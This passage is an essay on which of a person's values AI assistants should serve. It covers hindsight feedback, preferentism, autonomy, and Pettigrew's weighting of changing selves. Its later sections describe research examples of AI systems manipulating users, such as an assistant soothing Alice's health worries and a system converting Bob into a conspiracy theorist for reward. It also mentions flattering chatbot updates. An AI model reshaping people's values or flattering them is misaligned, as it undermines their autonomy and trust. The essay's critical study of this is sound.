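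Computer scientists call a rating given after the outcome is known "hindsight feedback". Kaiqu Liang and colleagues developed a way to train chatbots on it in "RLHS: Mitigating Misalignment in RLHF with Hindsight Simulation" (2025). They point out that someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and that the advice influences her guess. A shopper who hasn't yet bought a television may give high marks to a chatbot that lets her wrongly believe it has the feature she wants. Waiting for real purchases would be slow, so they simulated what would happen next and showed the evaluator the result before asking for a rating. In tests on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses, chatbots trained with hindsight served users better than those trained on immediate ratings.

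The television is a favourable case for hindsight, because the missing feature is easy to notice and nobody decides afterwards that she never wanted it. Hindsight may mislead in other cases. If the woman's business fails because of a recession, she may blame good advice. If the advice was bad, she may have come to accept the result, as people apparently do after a break-up or a refusal of tenure, and rate the advice too generously. She also sees only what followed from the advice she took. A simulation could show her what would have followed from the other answer, but somebody has to make sure that it is accurate. If the advice has changed what she cares about, her later rating expresses her new values, which raises the separate problem of which values should count.

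Hindsight is therefore most useful when the consequences arrive soon, have an obvious cause and matter to the person for reasons that won't change in the meantime. A helper might ask the cellist each morning whether she is glad of how she spent the previous evening. If on most mornings for a month she regrets having watched videos, that is much better evidence than a single remark about wanting to practise.

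### Six things a helper could follow

In "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" (2020), Iason Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI system could try to follow: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, her revealed preferences, her informed preferences, her interests, or values. By values he means moral standards, whether hers or society's, rather than whatever she personally cares about. Suppose that at eleven at night the cellist tells her phone to play another video. Her instruction is to play it. She may intend to relax for five minutes, but judging by her record, she wants another hour. If she were thinking of tomorrow's rehearsal, she might prefer to stop. It is probably in her interest to sleep. A moral standard might require the phone to play the video quietly because her neighbour has a baby. In "Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment" (2026), Li notes that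 such aims serve different purposes.

A helper who relies on a person's choices, or revealed preferences, has plenty of evidence and little room to substitute his own tastes for hers. Milli and colleagues explain that economists often trust choices over statements because people may not act as they say they will, or may say what they think a researcher wants to hear. But Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that choices reflect addictions, passing fashions and pressure from other people as well as values. For example, a woman who puts her career before her friends makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or afraid of disappointing her father.

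Relying on informed preferences would correct the shopper's mistake about the television and still leave the decision to her. Edelman and colleagues argue that we can't work out what "full information" includes from the idea of a preference alone, so the helper has to bring in a judgement from elsewhere. This is a small problem in the shopper's case, since everyone agrees that she should know what she is buying. It is a bigger problem with the videos. The cellist wants different things at nine o'clock and at eleven, even though she has the same information both times and knows how she will feel tomorrow. The helper has to decide which of these wants to treat as the informed one.

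When someone can't yet judge for herself, or temporarily can't, a helper has to consider her interests directly. Parents do this for a baby, and so does the family of the severely depressed man Hawkins describes. If a helper did the same for a healthy adult, he would have to rely on his own theory of what is good for her, and every such theory has thoughtful opponents. An error in his theory would also affect everyone he helps, whereas an error in her own idea of a good life would mostly affect her.

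### Following people's own ideas of their good

Daniel Haybron and Tiberius address the same problem for governments in "Well-Being Policy: What Standard of Well-Being?" (2015). They argue that respect for persons forbids a government to base its policies on any one theory of well-being. They say it should promote what the people affected see as good for them, which means pleasure for hedonists and excellence for followers of Aristotle. They call this pragmatic subjectivism. Because it is a view about how to make policy, someone can accept it whatever she thinks well-being consists in.

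They want governments to follow people's personal welfare values rather than their mere preferences. A person's personal welfare values are those she sees as bearing on how well her own life goes. They don't include the cellist's preference for one more video, or the commitment to democracy for which Raibley's dissident gives her life, unless the dissident thinks it benefits her too. By this standard, a helper should side with the cellist's wish to practise if she thinks playing is part of what makes her life go well.

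The standard gives worse results for people whose values are bad for them. Haybron's own example is Claudia, an anxious lawyer who prefers wealth to happiness, and pragmatic subjectivism would apparently have policymakers help her get rich. Haybron can consistently say that this would not be good for her, but that a government isn't entitled to act on his opinion. This defence is more persuasive for Claudia, who has known other possibilities, than for Meena, whose family shamed her into wanting little. A government that only asked Meena what she valued would be treating the effects of that shaming as her own view of her good. It could partly avoid this by also offering her the chance to study and seeing whether she takes it.

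### Are preferences the wrong place to start?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that much of this discussion starts from mistaken assumptions, which are common in AI research and which they call "preferentism": that preferences adequately represent what people value, that rationality means satisfying them as fully as possible, and that an AI system should aim to satisfy them too. Against the first assumption, they argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. A ranking of preferences leaves out those reasons, so it is a poor guide when circumstances change. Two people may both prefer a quiet flat, one because she practises the cello there and the other because she has migraines. If the cellist starts practising in a studio instead, only the person with migraines still needs the quiet.

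Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to putting everything a person cares about on a single scale. The cellist may be unable to say how many rehearsals she would trade for a week with her sister. The two may not be comparable for her, however many questions the helper asks. They accept a single scale only for narrow tasks where people are willing to make such trade-offs.

They propose that an AI assistant should instead meet the standards of its role. A good doctor does not prescribe whatever her patients will rate most highly, and a good assistant would not flatter the woman with the business plan, even if she would rate it more highly for doing so. This explains what was wrong with the GPT-4o update more directly than a theory that requires us to find some deeper preference against flattery.

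An assistant can't be good at its job without knowing what would help the particular person, so it still needs evidence from her choices and statements. People also disagree about the standards for that job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the matter to negotiate them, which means other people will partly decide how the cellist's assistant treats her. She may reasonably mind that, even though she accepts other people having a say in how her doctor treats her.

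*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of them never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. This is evidence that preferentism is common, but not that it is mistaken. Edelman and colleagues want systems to represent the reasons behind people's values, but admit that methods for doing this are still mostly theoretical.

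### Who has the right to decide?

Even if a helper correctly concludes that the cellist's considered judgement is the better guide to her good, it doesn't follow that he may act against her present choice. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that each person knows her own circumstances and feelings far better than others do, and that when society interferes in her private affairs, it will probably do so wrongly. Robert Sugden argues in *The Community of Advantage* (2018) that people have an interest in being free to get whatever they turn out to want, whether or not they choose well or even consistently. He holds that a person can regard all her choices as her own without ranking them by how carefully she thought about them, so the cellist is as much herself at eleven o'clock as at nine.

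This is a good reason not to lock her phone. But a company can't use it to decide what to put on the screen, because the company has to show users something, and whatever it shows will influence what they choose. A company that arranges its feed to keep people watching can't claim that it is merely respecting their choices. Sugden's argument also supports giving people the means to restrict themselves, since they may want that too.

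Allcott and colleagues recommend policies that help people follow their own long-run preferences while leaving them as much freedom as possible. Their experiment shows one way to do this. The cellist can set a limit of half an hour and change it whenever she likes, but the change takes effect only the next day. She alone decides how long to watch, and she can't raise that evening's limit at eleven o'clock when she wants to continue. If she raises the limit every morning for a fortnight, the helper should stop believing that she wants to watch less.

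Suppose instead that a company imposed the same limit because it had inferred from her behaviour that she lacked self-control. That inference would be wrong about many people, and even where it was right, she could fairly complain that nobody had asked her. The stricter the measure and the harder it is to escape, the more reason there is to wait for her consent, unless she is in serious danger and can't give it.

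### When the signs stop agreeing

Stuart Armstrong, who wrote with Mindermann about why behaviour alone can't reveal values, explains why choices and considered judgement may come to disagree more often. He imagines a town that has only bright sunny days and snowstorms. Air pressure, wind, cloud and temperature always change together there, so a forecaster could identify the weather from any one of them. If the town began to have mild rain or cold clear days, the instruments would no longer all point to the same weather, and the forecaster would have to decide what each one measured.

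What people choose, what they say they want and what they later regret usually agree. Someone who regrets a holiday tends to complain about it and go somewhere else the next year. Witnesses sometimes lie in court, and people pay to be frightened at the cinema, but most people can recognise such exceptions without a theory of them. Armstrong worries that powerful AI systems could put people in situations unlike any they have known, where these signs may conflict. He thinks it would then be useless to ask whether to follow choices or regret, because neither would still be connected to what people value. We would first need an account of what values are.

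Armstrong only partly accepts the reply that wiser versions of ourselves could work out the answer later, because those versions might go wrong in ways that we can foresee but they could not.

Social media may be a mild example of what he describes. If a guest stays at a friend's table for three hours, he is almost certainly enjoying himself, since little else would keep him there. Three hours on a feed is weaker evidence that the user is enjoying herself, because a company chose the posts, out of millions, that it predicted would hold her attention. Ratings become weaker evidence in the same way once a company trains a chatbot to earn them. A helper therefore needs some evidence that nobody has been trying to influence, such as what the user tells a friend about her evenings, and he has to avoid making that a target too.

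## If a person's values change, or someone changes them, which of them should count?

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he later begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard the man who begs as someone else. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

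Parfit thinks the wife may feel that the young man no longer exists and that only he could release her from the promise. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) had argued that earlier commitments bind a person's later self less when the psychological connections between the two selves are weak. This helps the older man, who can say that the document expresses the wishes of someone he hardly resembles. But it also helps the younger man, because if the two are so distant, it is unclear whether the older man can release his wife from a promise she made to the younger one.

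The nobleman's ideals concern the peasants' good, and his wife's promise has moral weight of its own. But values can conflict over time in the same way when only a person's own good is at stake, as when the cellist wonders whether motherhood would suit her. This is no special problem for a hedonist, but if the cellist's good depends on what she wants or values, we have to say when she must want or value it.

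### Present values or later ones

According to standard decision theory, a person should choose by the values she has when she chooses. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) tests this with the example of Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. He would love the trip now but probably not at ninety, so it seems a poor purchase. A defender of present values can agree, because Erik presumably now wants to enjoy himself when he is old.

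This reply is less useful to Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his payments to effective charities. Once he accepts, he can't reverse the decision. He would like to accept, but he knows that by the time he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. He wants the money to go to charity, not to serve whatever values he may come to have. So by his present values, he should bind his older self, as the nobleman did.

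People often do something because they expect to be glad they did it. But what a person will be glad of can depend on what she chooses. In an example of Pettigrew's, Cheragh could write a novel that meets her present standards. Writing it would raise her standards, so she would wish she hadn't written it, but if she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had.

Even when a person is certain to be glad of a choice later, that can be a bad reason to make it. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah has a virus. A child she conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, but a child conceived three months later would not face that risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and be glad she had that child rather than another. Almost everyone would still tell her to wait. Her gladness would come from her bond with the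 child and would not be evidence that she had chosen well.

Krister Bykvist discusses a case like Cheragh's in "Prudence for Changing Selves" (2006). A woman knows that if she marries she will prefer being single, and if she stays single she will prefer being married. Suppose that as a wife she would rate her marriage at 5 and single life at 7, and as a single woman she would rate single life at 3 and marriage at 6. Bykvist argues that how she would feel about a life if she never led it is irrelevant, so she should compare the 5 with the 3, and marry. This seems right, since each of the other two ratings is of a life she would not be leading when she gave it. But she also has an opinion now, before choosing, and we still have to decide how much that should count.

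### Counting every self

Pettigrew struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He concluded that a person in his position should treat himself as a "corporate entity" made up of his past, present and future selves. This collective relies on his present beliefs about matters of fact. To value each possible life, it takes a weighted average of how his selves in that life would rate it.

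Suppose the cellist rates a childless life at 8, and would still do so later if she remained childless. By her present values, life with a child rates only 4, but by the values she would have as a mother it rates 9. To keep things simple, ignore her past selves. If w is the weight of her later self and 1 − w the weight of her present self, then

childless life = 8(1 − w) + 8w = 8,

life with a child = 4(1 − w) + 9w = 4 + 5w.

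Having the child scores higher only if w, the weight on her later self, is greater than 0.8. With equal weights, having the child scores 6.5, which is less than staying childless, so she should stay childless even though she would be more satisfied as a mother. This is because her later self would gain only one point from the child, while her present self would lose four.

Other choices can be justified with much less weight on the later self. Pettigrew's Aneri can train as a police officer or work in conservation. She rates police work at 3 now because it leaves little room for self-direction, but police officers tend to come to value conformity, so she would later rate it at 10. She would rate conservation work at 5 both now and later. She should join the police if her later self's ratings get more than two-sevenths of the weight.

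One could weight each self by how long it lasts. If the cellist would keep her present outlook for two more years and then have a mother's outlook for forty, the later self would get about 95 per cent of the weight, and she should have the child. Or one could give less weight to selves less closely connected to the present one, in the spirit of Parfit's view. But then the more a choice would change someone, the less its results would count. That is hard to accept for Hawkins's severely depressed man. His recovered self would be very unlike him, yet what that self would value should surely count for a great deal when his family decide about treatment.

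Another worry is that the cellist's present self will set the weights, so her present values will decide after all. I think this worry would be decisive only if she had to favour her present self. A trustee who manages money for several children has his own views but can still try to be fair to all of them.

Pettigrew's rule can also give different verdicts depending on how finely the person describes the outcomes, for instance whether she treats "having a child" as one outcome or splits it into "having a shy child" and "having an outgoing child". He therefore requires the description to include everything any of her selves will ever care about. This makes the verdict stable, but the cellist may not know what she will care about as a mother.

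### Are the two selves using the same scale?

The calculation assumes that a point means the same to the cellist now as it would to her as a mother. An interviewer could give the worst outcome she can think of a 0 and the best a 10, then work out her other ratings from the risks she would take, as with the imaginary arthritis treatment. But the 0 and the 10 are arbitrary, like the 0 and 100 that the Celsius scale assigns to water's freezing and boiling points, and another self would have her own best and worst outcomes.

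If a point on the mother's scale is worth half a point on the cellist's present scale, the mother's 9 becomes 4.5, and no weighting can justify having the child. If it is worth a third more than a point on the present scale, the 9 becomes 12, and the later self needs only half the weight to justify having the child. The choice of scale can therefore matter as much as the choice of weights.

One proposal is to assume that everyone's worst outcome is equally bad and their best equally good. Pettigrew objects with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrifying tortures. Each becomes his new worst outcome and raises his score for everything else, so the rule implies that he values a lemon ice cream more and more. The same problem arises for a new mother who can now imagine losing her child. The rule would imply that this dread had made her value the rest of her life more highly.

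The economist John Harsanyi proposed that we compare how well off people are by imagining being each of them. The cellist would ask whether she would rather be herself as she is, losing her place in the quartet, or herself as a mother, watching her child lose a job. If Paul is right about transformative experience, she can't imagine being a mother well enough to answer.

A third proposal, which Jacob Ross made for comparing moral theories, is to find things on which the two sides agree. If toothache and a walk in the sun each matter as much to the cellist after she has a child as they did before, we can use them to put her old and new values on the same scale. But she has to know that neither has changed in importance, and a month without sleep may make her value a quiet walk more than she used to. Pettigrew thinks that none of the standard proposals works for changing selves, though he defends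 a similar one.

But she may not need an exact scale. With equal weights, having a child comes out better only if motherhood would be worth more than 12 on her present scale, 50% more than the childless life she now likes. Friends who once felt as she does, and then had children, may be able to tell her whether that is likely.

### Acting for a value one does not yet grasp

Pettigrew's method treats a person's selves as rivals for her resources. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who already side with the self they hope to become. A student takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music. She can't yet hear what is good in it, so she keeps herself awake through a symphony by promising herself a treat. If somebody asks why she is listening, the treat is a bad answer, but she isn't yet entitled to say "because the music is beautiful".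 Callard calls the student's reason proleptic, meaning that she acts on a partial grasp of a value and expects to understand later what her real reason was.

If Callard is right, the student thinks that her present taste is defective and that she is learning to correct it. She would think she had failed if she ended up loving only the treats. On this view, she isn't choosing by her present values alone, since they don't yet include the music, and she isn't just guessing what a later self will like.

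Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, is a mild case. He values seriousness in all things and thinks joking is a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity a little more. If he spends time with his friend Gail, who has the balance right, his values will gradually come to match hers. Someone who thinks present values are the ones that count can handle this case easily, because Giang already wants his values to change in this way, and that desire favours seeing Gail.

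The theorist can say the same of the music student, who now wants to love music. But this doesn't explain why she wants to, and Callard's account does. The weakness of Callard's account is that the student can't check in advance whether the music is worth loving. A recruit to a cult may also feel that he dimly perceives a great truth and that his doubts show his inadequacy. The student is in a better position if people outside the class, who have nothing to gain from her enrolment, also love the music, and if she begins to hear more in it after a few months.

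### Why not simply want what one has?

*Preferences and Prudential Reasons*, in *Utilitas*, discusses a puzzle for the view that a person is better off when she gets what she prefers. She can make her preferences and the world match by changing either. The cellist might practise for ten years to win a place in an orchestra. Or, if such a thing existed, she could take a pill that made her want nothing more than to teach beginners in her current flat. The pill is much quicker and can't fail. Yet it seems absurd that she has as much reason to take the pill as to practise.

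A theorist of present values can reject the pill because the cellist wants to play in an orchestra, not just to have some desire or other satisfied. Pettigrew's weights give a similar answer in most cases. Suppose the orchestra rates 9 by her values now and later, while life on the pill rates 2 now and 10 later. Life on the pill then scores 2 + 8w, where w is the later self's share of the weight, so it beats the orchestra's 9 only if w is more than seven-eighths. Someone who counts only later values has to recommend the pill. So does a hedonist, if the pill would make the cellist happier than the orchestra would.

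It can still be sensible for a person to change her own wants, as when a dancer with a bad knee trains herself to love teaching. Her case differs from the pill because she has no way to satisfy her old desire, and because she comes to want the new life by finding out what is good in it. Her training would fail if she discovered that she was a bad teacher and bored by children, whereas the pill would work just as well for a life of counting grass.

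This second difference seems more important to me. If the pill would relieve a hopeless longing, the dancer might reasonably take it, as people take painkillers. But her contentment afterwards would be no evidence of whether teaching suited her.

### Pausing to refine one's values

A person's values are often vague, and she could make them more precise before she acts. London and Mohseni (2025) prove in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that, under certain conditions, pausing to do this has positive expected utility. In their opening example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange. When they think about why they want it, they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can have what they want.

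The theorem for a single person works in the same way. Suppose the cellist's best option is to give more of her time to music, which she rates at 6. On reflection, she sees that this could mean playing in a quartet or giving solo recitals, which she had not distinguished. She expects one to be worth 8 to her and the other 4, but she doesn't yet know which. If she commits herself to "more music" without thinking further, she is equally likely to end up with either, for an average of 6. If she thinks first, she can choose the one worth 8. In general, if u₁ and u₂ are the values she will put on the two versions, and q is the chance that she would have ended up with the first, then

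E[max(u₁, u₂)] > E[qu₁ + (1 − q)u₂] = U₀,

where E is the average she expects and U₀ is the value she puts on the option now. The better of two unequal things is always worth more than a mixture of them.

The proof assumes that her present rating of the option equals the rating she expects to give it after reflection, so she can't already expect reflection to raise or lower it. She must think it possible that the two versions differ in value, either version must be possible, and she must be able to choose between them afterwards. Reflection must also involve no loss of time, effort or anything else she values. If each round of reflection instead involves a fixed loss and brings less benefit than the last, London and Mohseni show that she should continue until the loss from the next round would exceed the benefit she expects from it.

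These conditions are reasonable for someone choosing between kinds of music. But the theorem measures the gain by the values she has after reflecting, and reflection can distort them. The women in Virginia who wrote down why they liked their posters chose by tastes that didn't last, yet by the theorem's measure they would have gained.

London and Mohseni also say that they are modelling a person who makes her existing commitments more precise, not one whose values are transformed by an experience. So the theorem doesn't settle whether the cellist's present or later values should count, but it may help her avoid having to choose. When two values conflict, a finer description can reveal an option that is better by both values, such as a quartet that rehearses in her living room while the baby sleeps. The theorem about such conflicts guarantees her only some chance of finding such an option,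 and the chance may be tiny.

### Systems that can change the values they serve

So far, the person herself has chosen whether to change. Other people and software can also change her values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with Alice, who has health problems. She tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Like the nobleman's wife, the assistant must choose between an earlier and a later instruction. But it could also soothe Alice's worries about her health until she no longer minded what she ate. She would then be truly satisfied, though the Alice who gave the first instruction would be horrified.

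Most methods of training AI systems assume that a person has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues instead use a separate reward function for each state of mind she could be in. The same action can then score high on one of these functions and low on another, and there may be no course of action that is best according to all of them. The system's actions can change her state of mind as well as the world, and so can change which reward function she has.

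In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob would now score the theories at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores them at +100. If the system tries to maximise his satisfaction at each moment, it loses 100 on the first day and gains 100 on every later day, so over three days or more it does best by converting him. A system that learns from the scores will find this strategy even if nobody intends it to.

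Carroll and colleagues examine eight goals that designers might give such a system.

| Goal | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfy her at each moment, by her values at that moment | The system gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| Do what her final values approve | It may change her in any way that ends in approval |
| Do what her initial values approve | It may hold her to values she would have outgrown |
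| Do what the values she would have had without it approve | It can't help her improve on those values, and may still influence her badly |
| Satisfy her at each moment, without altering how her values develop | It can often do nothing at all |
| Satisfy her at the next step only | Some harmful influence works in one step, and the system can't plan |
| Serve the one set of values that its designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it, and serving it may still lead her away from it |
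| Act only if every version of her would find the result at least as good as inaction | It can often do nothing at all |

A system could do harm by serving a person's initial values. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's case of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. Once he is a poet, he will hate it. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however much he comes to dislike it.

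Designers also can't solve the problem by choosing how far ahead the system plans. A system that plans only one step ahead won't convert Bob, because it would lose too much on the first day. But it will show people misleading headlines, which get a click today and lose their trust next week. A system that plans further ahead will avoid the headlines but will still convert Bob.

The examples are simple, and they prove that each goal fails in some cases, but not how often it would fail with real users. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designers know exactly how each action would change a person, which nobody does. The assumption strengthens their conclusion in one respect, because it means that better knowledge of people's minds would not remove the difficulty. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose values are changing without a theory of how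 to do it.

The paper's most important observation may be that one can't tell from the scores alone whether an influence is bad. Suppose Bob hates exercise, and the system can turn him into someone who loves it. All the scores could be the same as in the previous example, yet many people would now want the system to go ahead. A model that contains only what Bob wants at each moment leaves out whatever makes the difference.

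### Final endorsement

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI systems will influence what people value, and ask how to limit this influence. One of their limits is reflective endorsement. To apply it, we consider the whole course of events from the person's point of view at the end of some period. The course passes unless she would then much prefer some change to it that had been readily available. A school year would pass if the student cursed her teacher in October but is grateful in June. A year of phone use would fail if the man regrets it, even though he enjoyed every hour.

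The obvious objection is that the system may have produced the endorsement. Alice's assistant passes the test if its soothing worked. Carroll and colleagues say that judging by final values gives a system "carte blanche" to influence people. Even a system that plans just one day ahead would convert Bob, because only the converted Bob's opinion counts. Kanwal and Tran make endorsement a condition instead of a goal, which helps somewhat because the system gets no extra reward for more enthusiastic approval. But the system can still meet the condition by changing what a person approves of instead of treating her well.

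Kanwal and Tran therefore add four other limits. The system should not set a person's short-term wants against her deeper values. It should not shift her preferences too far or too fast, compared with how they would have developed otherwise. It should not make her beliefs about relevant facts less accurate. And when its estimate of what she wants is uncertain, it should keep her options open. The limit on false beliefs would protect Bob from most conspiracy theories. It would protect Alice if the assistant told her that burgers were harmless, but not if it gradually made her care less about living to eighty. The limit on the size and speed of change is meant to prevent that, but a system that changed her values slowly enough might stay within it.

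This limit can also protect preferences that ought to change. Meena's family taught her to want little, so a system that had to leave her preferences roughly as they would have been without it could not help her much. Kanwal and Tran admit that a comparison with no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. They leave open how to set the limits and what to compare with, and most of the hard cases would depend on those choices.

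The test of final endorsement can also rule out good changes. Writing a novel raised Cheragh's standards so much that she wishes she had not written it. An assistant that had encouraged her to write it would fail the test, even though she has become a better judge of novels. The result may also depend on when she is asked, since after ten years she might no longer regret the book. A person's approval at the end is some evidence that things went well for her, but we also need to know how she came to approve.

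### Persuasion, education and manipulation

Suppose Alice stops worrying about eating burgers. A doctor may have shown her test results proving that an occasional burger would do her no harm. She may have taken a nutrition course and learned to judge such things for herself. Or her assistant may have noticed that she worries less when it is cheerful, and sent her a joke each time she hesitated over the menu. Alice ends up with the same preference in all three cases, and she may endorse it equally.

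The doctor persuaded Alice with evidence that bears on the question, and he would have told her to give up burgers if the results had been bad. The assistant's jokes would have worked whatever her results were, which seems to be the main thing wrong with them, as it was with the pill. They have a second fault if they would stop working once Alice understood what they were for. Christman's test is whether she would feel alienated from a desire if she reflected on how she acquired it. The test is useful here, provided that the assistant hasn't also changed how she reflects.

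Influence can be honest without giving reasons, so a lack of reasons isn't enough to make it manipulation. Giang's values change because he likes Gail's company, and she never argues for frivolity, but he knows what is happening and has chosen it. A small child who learns to share her toys can't assess the reasons for sharing, and Aristotle thought that moral education had to begin with habit. When it goes well, this is education because it also gives her the ability to question what she learned. Parents who taught their daughter to share but punished her for asking why would be closer to Meena's family.

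Sticking to the truth is not enough either. The assistant could mislead Alice by sending her a true story every day about someone who ate burgers and lived to a hundred. A fair persuader would also mention burger eaters who died younger. One could partly test whether an AI system is fair in this way by giving it the opposite evidence and seeing whether it then tried to move her the other way.

The person can also say in advance which kinds of influence she accepts. Carroll and colleagues note that their model cannot directly express such wishes, because its reward functions score what happens but not the change from one reward function to another. Alice could tell her assistant that it may change her mind with medical evidence but not by cheering her up. This gives her present self authority over how she changes but leaves open what she will end up wanting. She demands less than the nobleman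 does, and her later self has less reason to resent it. She could still choose badly, for instance by forbidding anyone to challenge a belief that is hurting her.

The nobleman asked his wife to ignore any later change of mind, whatever its cause. But when he asks her to revoke the document, she can find out why he changed his mind. Perhaps he has spent ten years among the peasants and learned that moneylenders would take the land from them within a year. His younger self would have wanted to know that, and she has some reason to think he would have released her from her promise. If he has only grown used to comfort, this is the change he feared when he asked her to promise.
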